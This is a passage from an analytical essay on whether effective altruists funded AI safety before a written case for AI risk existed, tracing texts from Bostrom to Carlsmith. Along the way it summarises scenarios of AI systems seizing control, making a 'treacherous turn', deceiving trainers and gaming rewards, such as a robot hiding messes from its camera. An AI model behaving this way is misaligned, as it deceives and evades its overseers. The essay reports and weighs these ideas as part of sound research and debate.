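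The book's greatest strength is how patiently Bostrom followed up apparent solutions. He argued that even if the machine in the paperclip story were told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop, it could never be completely certain of its count. It would always gain a little by checking again, so it would have reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. He gave similar treatment to sealing the machine off from the world, setting alarms that shut it down, and building it only to answer questions.

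His account of the leap is less secure. Bostrom summarised it in a formula:

speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard each further improvement is to make. Suppose the system does most of its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in step with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, growth is steady. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. So the formula allows either explosive or steady growth, depending on recalcitrance, which nobody had measured. Bostrom gave reasons for thinking recalcitrance might be low around the human level, and he thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

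In May 2019, Tom Adamczewski published *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, an analysis he had done at FHI that made it clearer how much the rest of the book depends on the sudden leap. In Adamczewski's (2019) reading, the leap supports three other claims: that one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that people could not learn to control AI by trial and error, and that a system could make a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If progress were gradual, weaker systems would presumably attempt the same deception first and get caught.

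Bostrom wrote while deep learning was taking off but said little about it. He discussed training by reward as one of several ways to give a machine a goal, and spent more time on goals that programmers might write down. He cited surveys in which AI experts put the chance of human-level machines by 2040 at 50%. He gave no figure of his own for the chance that such machines would cause a catastrophe, and he warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

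The book gives a full written justification for concern about AI, but only about a project that leaps ahead of the rest of the world. People who had stopped expecting such a leap needed a different text to justify their concern.

### Machine learning enters the argument, 2016 to 2019

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that six machine learning researchers posted in June 2016, gave engineers something they could test. They imagined an office cleaning robot and asked what could go wrong:

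- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the dirt.
- It hides a mess from its own camera, since its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- It has to judge thousands of small cases for itself, because asking a person about each one would take too long.
- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket.
- It learns its job in an office and then makes dangerous mistakes on a factory floor.

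"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that people could discuss accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios, and it said little about superintelligence. Its authors included Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, all of whom Open Philanthropy had consulted about AI. Avoiding extreme scenarios helped the paper reach colleagues who disliked Bostrom's stories. It also meant that the paper made no case for ranking AI above malaria, since a reader could accept all of it and still expect ordinary engineering to solve the problems.

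Christiano returned to the subject of catastrophe in March 2019 with a short online essay, *What failure looks like*, which doesn't rely on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. In one of its two scenarios, companies and governments hand more and more work to systems trained to improve things that can be measured. For example, a policing system learns to reduce reported crime, which it can do partly by discouraging people from reporting it. Each measure keeps improving while the thing people cared about gets worse, and eventually people understand too little of what is happening to correct it. Burden and colleagues observe that this scenario has no clear point of no return, and that people might survive it after losing most of their control.

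In the other scenario, training happens to produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They cooperate as long as cooperation benefits them. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes some of them to fail, the failures spread, and people can't regain control.

Christiano described these futures vividly but spent little time arguing that they were likely, and he gave no probabilities. Burden and colleagues note that the first story probably depends on strong competitive pressure to explain why people keep using systems that some of them have already warned about.

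*Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger and four co-authors released in June 2019, described how a system could acquire a goal that nobody gave it, a step that both Bostrom and Christiano had left vague. Training is a search through many possible programs for one that scores well. The program it finds may itself search for ways of achieving some goal, and that goal can differ from what the score measures. Evolution is a precedent, because it favoured humans who spread their genes, but humans now use contraception.

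Hubinger and his co-authors gave conditions under which such a program might deceive its trainers. It would have to care about outcomes beyond the current round of training, understand that training could change its goal, and expect that threat to end eventually. Behaving well during training would then help it pursue its own goal later. This explains in machine learning terms how a treacherous turn could happen, and researchers can look for each condition separately. But when the paper appeared, nobody had shown a trained system deceiving its trainers this way. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, called the idea important for long-term research and added that its relevance to current practice was "yet to be demonstrated".

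Critics also published more in these years. Christiano himself argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version usually precedes any important technology, especially when many people are trying to build it. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies and found them rare. In January 2019 Eric Drexler of FHI questioned the idea that advanced AI would be a single, general agent. He proposed that it could consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources, which people would combine as needed.

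### Ngo and Adamczewski on the changing reasons

Richard Ngo, then a young AI safety researcher, went to a conference on advanced AI in early 2019 and was struck by how much the people there differed about why their field mattered. He had taken the arguments he heard for versions of one idea. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, now counted at least six, any of which a person could believe without the others:

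- A powerful machine that maximises the wrong goal will seize control. This is the classic argument.
- Even with a perfect description of the right goal, nobody knows how to make a machine adopt it.
- AI systems built with familiar methods will gradually come to run the economy, and competition will punish anyone who slows down to make them safe.
- No human being is safe with absolute power, so an AI that faithfully follows even a kind person's values could ruin the long-term future.
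- People could use obedient AI to invent weapons or to make a dictatorship permanent.
- AI will change the world so much that steering it is worth a try, even if nobody can say exactly what might go wrong.

Several of these arguments overlap, and Ngo called his division subjective. He thought the list should worry readers a little because, although more arguments for a conclusion normally make it more likely, weak arguments are easy to produce. He also shared the worry about justification drift that Garfinkel had raised a few months earlier.

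Ngo also offered a defence, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have worried that they would be used deliberately, go off by accident, set off a much larger chain reaction than expected, or destabilise politics. A movement against them in the 1930s might have been just as divided about its reasons, and it would have been right to worry. The comparison shows that people can worry about a real danger for a jumble of reasons, but not that AI is such a danger. One of the four nuclear fears, the runaway chain reaction, also turned out to be unfounded.

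Four months later, Adamczewski reached a sharper conclusion, that the newer arguments dropped parts of Bostrom's case and were generally worked out in less detail. Christiano and Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, no longer relied on a sudden leap in AI capabilities but still worried about machines with the wrong goals. They did not seem to take a position on whether the harm would be existential. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that slowly erodes human values. These dangers require neither a sudden leap nor machines with the wrong goals, but Adamczewski thought they would rarely be existential in scale. Longtermists had ranked AI so highly because they expected a permanent catastrophe, so an argument that establishes only serious harm gives them much less reason for that ranking.

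The discussion under a summary of his post exposed a gap in the gradual version, which doesn't explain why people wouldn't fix a slowly improving AI's goals while it is still weak. One safety researcher replied that the fault might be obvious but hard to repair, and that a flawed system might be useful enough for people to keep running it. That is plausible, since people do keep using flawed products. The same researcher admitted that they expected humanity to cope, mostly out of general faith in its ability to deal with problems. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents while people around the world disagreed bitterly about what to do.

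Neither Ngo nor Adamczewski could tell whether individuals had changed their reasons. A commenter on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* suggested three possibilities. The original arguments might have drawn in new people who then disagreed with them, the original proponents might have changed their minds, or readers might have misunderstood what the proponents had always thought. The commenter thought either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. A reader of Adamczewski offered a simpler explanation, that plenty of people in 2010 thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and the community had since let in people who held that view.

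That last explanation would be a composition effect like the one in the surveys. It probably accounts for some of the new concern about policy and war. It explains the argument about gradual loss of control less well, because that argument developed within the field. Another reader doubted that believers in the leap had ever needed to think it likely, since even a modest chance of it could justify preparing. On that reading, evidence for gradual progress weakens Bostrom's case but doesn't refute it.

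### The reports of 2020 and 2021

Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, provided a comparison between AI and other risks that earlier arguments lacked. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10, against 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Readers could now see how much AI's lead over other dangers depended on his estimate, which he explained in only part of a chapter.

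Ngo had called for clearer writing, and in September 2020 he published *AGI safety from first principles*. In it he reworked the classic argument for AI risk to apply to systems that learn through training, without assuming a sudden leap. Filan (2022) interviewed him about it in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. They spent part of the conversation on what intelligence is and whether a trained system would have goals at all, which earlier writers had tended to take for granted.

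Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report on AI timelines the same month. It replaced the private list behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate with a model anyone could inspect, and it gave roughly even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. Cotra did not try to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

Carlsmith's report set out the steps from powerful AI to disaster, gave each a probability, and multiplied them together. This put the chance of disaster by 2070 at about 5%. Burden and colleagues called the report the more rigorous and complete evaluation to date. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to criticise it and published their comments in December 2021. The reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same steps, and their overall estimates ran from far below 1% to more than 75%. Critics had rarely gone through the argument premise by premise before, and readers could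 now see exactly where they disagreed.

Here is how the twelve main texts compare. Under "probabilities", "timing" means that the author gives odds only for when advanced AI will arrive.

| Date | Text | Premises stated separately | Connected to machine learning | Answers objections | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Omohundro | Yes | No | Some | None |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's chapter | No | A little | Some | None |
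| Late 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky | No | A little | Yes | Hardly any |
| 2010 | Chalmers | Yes | No | Yes | Timing |
| July 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Partly | A little | Yes | Timing |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems* | No | Yes | Some | None |
| March 2019 | Christiano, *What failure looks like* | No | Yes | Few | None |
| June 2019 | *Learned Optimization* | Yes | Yes | Some | None |
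| March 2020 | Ord, *The Precipice* | Partly | Partly | Yes | Catastrophe |
| September 2020 | Ngo, *First principles* | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| September 2020 | Cotra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Timing |
| April 2021 | Carlsmith | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophe |

Some of these codes are debatable. Bostrom gets "partly" for his premises because he defends each one at length but leaves readers to assemble most of the argument from several chapters. A more generous coder might give him a "yes". The clearest patterns are in the machine learning column, which is nearly empty before 2016, and the probabilities column, which has no figure for catastrophe until 2020. Estimates had circulated earlier, such as the 10% extinction risk in 80,000 Hours' 2016 guide, but with hardly any argument behind them.

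Professional philosophers took up the case mostly after these texts appeared. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini) reviewed the argument from power-seeking for a philosophy journal, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of analysis to the sceptics' arguments.

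### What the number of papers measures

A dozen texts may seem few for a field that was publishing steadily by then. Riedel and Deibel (2020) built a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI, and tried to include every formal paper from 17 organisations that worked on it. They found about 360 for 2016 to 2020, or around 72 a year. For technical work, they gave these totals for the last two years:

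| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from anyone | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Blog posts and other web pages | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall and warned against strong conclusions from any of their data. The pandemic may have contributed, though the number of conference papers on policy and strategy rose. They had probably not yet come across some recent papers. Papers from outside the 17 organisations (the second row minus the first) rose from 19 to 32, so research may also have been spreading to new places. The web figures are the least reliable, because the database covered blogs haphazardly.

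They counted a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it. Other counts are far larger because they don't require this. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, and that yearly output more than quadrupled. The average of about 5,000 a year is over fifty times the 92 technical papers in the database for 2019. ETO included work on fairness and on explaining a model's decisions, much of which would have been written even if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

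Juric and colleagues searched three academic databases and also found rapid growth from 2015. Research on interpreting models contributed most of it, and near-term uses in medicine, transport and robotics drove much of the rest. Papers on reward hacking and on switching systems off safely, which are closer to Bostrom's concerns, remained scarce. The journal *Expert Systems with Applications* published 249 of the technical papers in their sample, more than any other journal.

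Even the narrow count is a poor measure of how closely anyone had examined the case for AI risk. A technical paper usually takes the problem as given. A safer way for robots to explore a building is useful whether or not machines will ever seek power, and a hundred papers like that would not make Bostrom's premises any more or less certain. Ngo had asked researchers to state which problem their work addressed and what it assumed, which suggests that many did not.

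The counting rules also exclude much of the argument. Christiano's essay, Ngo's two pieces and Adamczewski's analysis all appeared as web pages, so they are not among the 360 formal papers. Riedel and Deibel required that the author be motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well, so a sceptic's paper arguing that there was no such challenge might be left out too.

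## Did commitment come before written justification?

Effective altruists put substantial money and careers into AI safety two to five years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. This was one to five years before anyone published a full case for the work that applied to modern machine learning or put a probability on each step. The charge that commitment came first is therefore true only if Bostrom's book doesn't count as the written justification.

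### The lags

Three commitments have usable dates. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy made its first large AI grant, $5.6 million for Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. 80,000 Hours put AI first in its career guide late that year, dated November in the table below. By Todd's estimate, AI safety received about a tenth of the movement's giving in 2019, treated here as mid-2019.

The written justifications are *Superintelligence*, Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* and Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Lags are in years, and a plus sign means the commitment came first.

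| Commitment | Book-length case (July 2014) | Case tied to machine learning (September 2020) | Separate premises with probabilities (April 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large grant (August 2016) | −2.1 | +4.1 | +4.7 |
| Top career ranking (late 2016) | −2.3 | +3.8 | +4.4 |
| A tenth of funding (2019) | −5.0 | +1.2 | +1.8 |

Every commitment came after the book and before both later texts, so whether commitment came first depends on which text counts as the justification. Using a different commitment date changes the lags but not this order. Starting from the OpenAI grant of March 2017 shortens the lags before the later texts by seven months. Starting from March 2015, when Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, lengthens them, but that decision still came eight months after the book. AI's share of Open Philanthropy's own grants may have reached a tenth as early as 2016, when it received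 about $11 million out of a little over $100 million.

The middle column is the least certain, because Ngo was not the first to connect AI risk with machine learning. Here is the same calculation with two earlier texts.

| Commitment | *Concrete Problems* (June 2016) | *What failure looks like* (March 2019) | *First principles* (September 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large grant | −0.2 | +2.6 | +4.1 |
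| Top career ranking | −0.4 | +2.3 | +3.8 |
| A tenth of funding | −3.1 | −0.3 | +1.2 |

*Concrete Problems* did not make a case for catastrophic risk, and Christiano gave little argument that his scenarios were likely. So Ngo's is the earliest of the three texts to give an argument for ranking AI risk highly that an outsider could check.

Karnofsky's posts of May 2016 are harder to classify. He published them three months before the first large grant, used an example from machine learning, and gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If they count as written justification, both 2016 lags become slightly negative, meaning the writing came first. But his estimate depended on an unpublished list of research problems, and he gave no probability of catastrophe.

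Even saying whether *Superintelligence* came before or after the commitment assumes that people acted on what Bostrom wrote. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, a video response to the 2020 interview, objects that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in the book or in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. If that is right, the book is less flawed than he suggested. It would also mean that a looser version of the argument was spreading by word of mouth, and we can learn little from the book's publication date about when anyone could have checked that version.

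David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written many critiques of longtermism, would set a higher standard than any in the tables. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he examines attempts to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power, and concludes that the theorems do not establish the version of instrumental convergence that the argument for catastrophe needs. Anyone who wants that premise proved before spending money would say that the lag between commitment and justification has not ended. Requiring proof asks too much of donors, since people insure against plenty of dangers that nobody has proved. It is more reasonable to ask how much spending an unproved premise can justify.

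### Whether the commitment began earlier

The dates so far are for institutions, but Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that their founders had cared about AI and existential risk from the start. She spent four years reading effective altruists' public writing online and drew on 4,836 items for the paper. She found that material for the general public was about giving to fight poverty, while committed members discussed AI and the far future among themselves.

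Gleiberman's evidence about the founders is strong. Toby Ord was writing with Bostrom by 2004 and worked at FHI in 2007, when he came up with Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped make its first logo. That year Carl Shulman posted an agenda on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum, that she considers virtually identical to present-day longtermism. Beckstead talked to the press about global poverty while writing a thesis about the far future. In 2012 MacAskill observed with approval that new members tended to arrive worried about poverty or animals and were often then convinced by the arguments about existential risk.

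If the commitment dates from February 2012, when the Centre for Effective Altruism launched, it came 2.4 years before *Superintelligence*. But Omohundro's paper and Yudkowsky's chapter had been out for four years when the Centre launched, so even with this early date, commitment came before written justification only if one considers those texts inadequate.

In the press, Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* makes a harsher version of the argument, saying that the movement's leaders deliberately used poverty to attract donors and recruits for AI. Gleiberman describes a recruitment "funnel", but she also writes that she has no doubt about the sincerity of the people involved. She interviewed nobody, so her sources can't settle what they intended. She also gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, so her paper gives much less evidence of how many ordinary members shared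 their views. One organisation put its interest in AI at the top of a public career guide in 2016, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had wanted to hide that interest.

Gleiberman's account fits Karnofsky, who had the most influence over the money, less well than it fits Ord or Beckstead. She cites his 2016 posts on making AI safety a priority, but he had been a public sceptic until 2014, and the large grants began only after he changed his mind. Ord and Beckstead's early interest explains why the movement had people ready to persuade him, but not why he changed his mind when he did.

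### Four explanations for the missing years

Even if the lags are positive, they don't explain why a movement devoted to careful reasoning took until 2020 or 2021 to write out the case for one of its main causes.

Zhang (2021), who worked at Rethink Priorities, argued in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* that effective altruists look harder for evidence that supports what they already want to believe. Zhang added that a group can be biased even if none of its members are. People who start cryptocurrency companies are those who expect prices to rise the most, so a survey of founders will give an optimistic forecast even if every founder is honest. Similarly, the people who write about AI risk are mostly those who found it convincing enough to work on.

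Zhang proposed testing for motivated reasoning by looking at the direction of errors. Honest researchers make mistakes in both directions, but if motivated reasoning is common, checks should mostly find errors that helped the author's cause, and closer study should mostly make a project look less valuable. Zhang thought that several estimates from animal charities and career advisers fitted this pattern, but there were almost no published estimates for longtermist work to check. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the funder did many such calculations internally, and that AI projects often came out nearly as likely to do harm as good. A grantmaker reasoning toward a favourite conclusion would not usually get that answer, but outsiders could not see the calculations.

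The test gives mixed results for estimates of AI risk. Garfinkel lowered his estimate by about a factor of ten as he examined the classic argument, ending at 0.1 to 1% for the next century. Carlsmith raised his from roughly 5% by 2070 to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* calls the original 5% "much too low". These few cases don't show the one-sided errors that Zhang's theory predicts, but they can't rule out the selection effect, because nearly everyone who gave an estimate already took the subject seriously.

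Perhaps people believed the case for AI safety because others they trusted did. Garfinkel thought people had deferred too much, and had underestimated how uncertain and even optimistic many prominent members were. A colleague who disagreed with much of his account of the period agreed about deference. He remembered people in 2016 repeating that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning that they expected advanced AI soon, when nobody could say which people or how short. He also remembered others spending hours interpreting brief third-hand remarks, and thought they would have learned more from an online course in machine learning.

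*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. The experts expressed more opposition to the field's standard views than McLean's team had expected, and the field seemed more divided than outsiders might infer. This supports Garfinkel's point about misreading, but the group was small and the interviews took place some years after the main commitments.

The movement's institutions may have made deference easier. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe a community that recruits through web forums and career advice and produces its own forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might join a university group, read *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company and keep up with research on the same forums that first interested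 her.

This explains how a belief can spread, but true beliefs spread this way too. Medicine also trains its own members and judges its own research. The important difference is how much outsiders check the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers escaped academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Thorstad's *Epistemics Part 1 Introduction*, which opens a series of posts on how the movement forms its beliefs, says the movement already does some of this well, then discusses what it could improve.

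Academics are partly to blame for the lack of outside scrutiny. In a forum comment, Thorstad writes that when leading journals reject his critiques of effective altruism, it is usually because referees or editors think the positions he attacks are too weak to deserve a response. This is one author's account of his own rejections, but if it is typical, sceptical professors in 2016 had little reason to write careful rebuttals, so effective altruists had few to read.

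Funders may have had a good case that they didn't publish. Karnofsky said this was true of his timing estimate, and the 2020 discussion gives some idea of how far publication could lag behind conversation. Garfinkel's colleague remembered that staff had already moved on from Bostrom's model by summer 2017. If that is right, Christiano's influential post against a sudden leap, published in February 2018, came at least five months after they had moved on.

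An argument could easily go unpublished for months, but four years is harder to believe. Cotra's 2020 model fits the timing estimate Karnofsky published in 2016, which suggests that his advisers' guesses were not wild, though Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, so this was not an independent check. There is no similar comparison for the chance of catastrophe. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had only a rough impression of it, so Open Philanthropy, at least, probably had no unpublished version of Carlsmith's argument then.

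Defenders still appeal to private knowledge. In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, a blogger who now works at the research group Forethought recalls wondering whether people had thought enough before deciding that AI was a major existential risk. Meeting the movement's leaders made the blogger much more confident in their decision-making. Readers who haven't met the leaders can't use that evidence, and Karnofsky's list had the same problem.

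Some of the later texts exist because the earlier commitment paid for them. Cotra and Carlsmith both wrote their reports as Open Philanthropy employees. Carlsmith introduced himself as one in a March 2022 talk to a Harvard student group (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*). Open Philanthropy also organised the review of his report. According to the form Aschenbrenner filled in (*Alignment report reviewer questions*, 2021), reviewers were to send their answers to Open Philanthropy, which would normally share them with Carlsmith so that he could improve the next version. Reviewers could also send private remarks.

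Open Philanthropy published reviews that put the risk far below 1%, which a funder looking only for support would not have done. A critic could still say that it made the decision, paid for the argument and chose the judges. But the field probably did need somebody to pay for a clear argument, because volunteers had produced little after Ben Goertzel asked for one in 2010.

Open Philanthropy could have paid for a full year's work on the argument in 2016. At the $300,000 that Farquhar assumed for an industry researcher, that work would have cost 1% of the OpenAI grant, so lack of money doesn't explain why the argument took so long. Zhang also noticed that independent criticism of Open Philanthropy seemed unrealistic because so many organisations and researchers depended on it.

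Dated internal documents would be the best evidence for distinguishing these explanations. If Open Philanthropy's notes from 2015 and 2016 already contained most of Carlsmith's premises, that would support private reasoning. Notes that mainly recorded which trusted people were worried would suggest deference, and a list of serious objections that staff had dropped without an answer would suggest motivated reasoning. Estimates that people wrote down before talking to one another would also help, because they would show how many had reached the conclusion independently. None of this is public. The available evidence consists of Karnofsky's unusually frank 2016 account, a handful of recollections and the later reports.

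On that evidence, deference best explains the wider movement's behavior, and private reasoning explains part of what Open Philanthropy did. Motivated reasoning may have contributed to both, but it is the hardest of the three to detect from outside.

### The case for acting early

A donor doesn't need a finished argument before paying someone to work on one. This defence accepts the positive lags and says they were sensible, because early money buys information that improves later and larger decisions. An example with invented numbers shows how far it goes:

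- There is a 5% chance that the danger from AI is real. If it is, AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If it isn't, the chance is zero. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 1%.
- A large safety programme would cost $20 billion. If the danger is real, the programme would lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19.5%.
- Half a percentage point of 8 billion people is 40 million lives. A donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000 would need $200 billion to save that many, so that is what the programme is worth if the danger is real.
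- Early research has a 10% chance of finding out whether the danger is real before anyone has to decide on the programme.

Starting the programme straight away would be a mistake. Its expected value is 5% of $200 billion, or $10 billion, which is half of what it costs. Research is still worthwhile because it might reveal that the programme is a bargain:

value of early research = 10% × 5% × ($200 billion − $20 billion) = $900 million

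That is about four times the $216 million that Open Philanthropy awarded for AI from 2015 to 2021. On these numbers, someone with only a rough argument and a low estimate of the risk could have approved all of those grants.

The $900 million is also a limit, and spending beyond it is justified only if it reduces the risk directly. At Open Philanthropy's average of $31 million a year, reaching that limit would take 29 years. If the whole movement had given its 2019 budget of $416 million a year to AI, it would have taken a little over two. The $20 billion programme is justified only if the chance of catastrophe is at least 2%, twice the figure in the example, so a donor who wants to spend on that scale needs a good argument for the higher figure.

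| Overall chance of catastrophe | Value of early research | Expected gain or loss from starting the $20 billion programme at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $90 million | Loses $19 billion |
| 1% | $900 million | Loses $10 billion |
| 2% | $1.8 billion | Breaks even |
| 10% | $1 billion | Gains $80 billion |

Garfinkel's range covers the top two rows. The early grants were easy to justify at the upper end of that range, but at the lower end research is worth less than half of what Open Philanthropy awarded. He thought his estimate was more than high enough to justify a lot of work, though Lempel and colleagues report that he found the arguments had been examined too little given how much had already been invested in them.

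If 80,000 Hours' estimate of about 10% is right, the large programme is worth starting immediately, without appealing to the value of information. The whole decision then depends on the 10%, so the thin published case for that figure in 2016 and 2017 is a more serious fault for people who believed it than for those who believed the low estimate.

The example counts only people alive today. A longtermist who includes future generations could multiply the $200 billion by thousands, and then almost any programme would pass, even on a weak argument. Karnofsky had refused, with good reason, to rely on calculations like that.

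The 10% chance that early research settles the question is the figure most open to challenge, because it depends on the money paying for people to find out whether the danger is real. The OpenAI and CSET grants made up about 40% of Open Philanthropy's AI awards, and neither was mainly for that purpose. Technical papers usually assumed the danger was real. The work that did test this, such as Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports, needed a few salaries. The value of information therefore justifies a small budget for such work better than it justifies most of Open Philanthropy's AI spending.

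The need to prepare is a better defence of the rest. A researcher may need five years or more to train, so a field that starts only when the danger is certain could start too late. Karnofsky had also accepted, under his policy of hits-based giving, that many grants would fail. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither excuses the lack of a written case, because a funder can train researchers and pay someone to examine the premises at the same time.

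The calculation also assumes that donors would stop if the research results were discouraging. Early commitment can make that less likely by changing who makes the decision. Gleiberman notes that many people who resisted the focus on AI seem to have drifted away from the movement after 2018. Those who stayed had moved their careers, hired staff and made friends in the field, and would find discouraging results harder to accept than a new donor would.

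### What changed after the reappraisals

One way to check that assumption is to see what effective altruists did after Garfinkel, Ngo and Adamczewski questioned the reasons for working on AI.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of Open Philanthropy's grants | About 5% (2018) | About 15% (2021) |
| AI's place in 80,000 Hours' ranking | First (2018) | First (2022) |
| 80,000 Hours' estimate of the risk | 1 to 10% (2017) | About 10% (2022) |
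| Garfinkel's estimate | Probably 1 to 10% | 0.1 to 1% (2020) |
| Carlsmith's estimate | About 5% (2021) | More than 10% (2022) |

Funding did not fall after Garfinkel's talk, and Open Philanthropy made its largest AI grant of the period, to CSET, in the year that followed. CSET works on policy, so the grant would suit a funder that had become less sure about the risk of accidents with superintelligent machines, but nothing in the public record connects it to Garfinkel's criticism. Yearly totals also vary too much to show whether funding would have grown faster without that criticism.

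Not all critics had asked for cuts, so steady funding does not mean that everyone ignored them. Garfinkel wanted better arguments, and Carlsmith's report and 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile provided some. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a new donor financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes for analysis relevant to its views about AI. FTX went bankrupt within two months, and the fund dissolved.

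Zhang was less pleased with the effect of the motivated reasoning critique, writing a year later that it had provoked a lot of heated discussion but had not, as far as Zhang knew, changed any important decision. Some readers thought this too harsh, because people who become more careful after reading a blog post rarely say so.

Scrutiny of the arguments probably doesn't fully explain why estimates of the risk rose. AI systems improved quickly between 2020 and 2022, which gave anyone who expected transformative AI to take decades reason to reconsider. That progress could have strengthened the case for working on AI safety, regardless of how good the arguments that first drew people in were.

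Commitment went further in 2025, when 80,000 Hours made AI the focus of the whole organisation. *The soul of EA is in trouble* complained that this was "effectively saying the analysis is done". Its author had gone to an effective altruist retreat expecting hard questions about which interventions work best, but found nearly everyone there already divided between technical AI safety and AI policy. *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, by a member of 80,000 Hours' staff, partly answers this complaint. It argues that the organisation should keep teaching effective altruism's habits of thought, including how to compare causes, because making AI go well requires people who have them.

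In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) writes that some people expect the movement to fade away as AI safety grows, and others want it to return to global health and animals. He proposes instead that effective altruists widen their commitment again, to the whole transition to a society with very advanced AI, including neglected subjects such as the welfare, character and persuasive power of AI systems. Each of these subjects would need its own case, since an argument that AI might seize power doesn't show that AI welfare deserves money. MacAskill first wrote the proposal as a memo for that year's Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting about the movement's direction, and posted it publicly in October.
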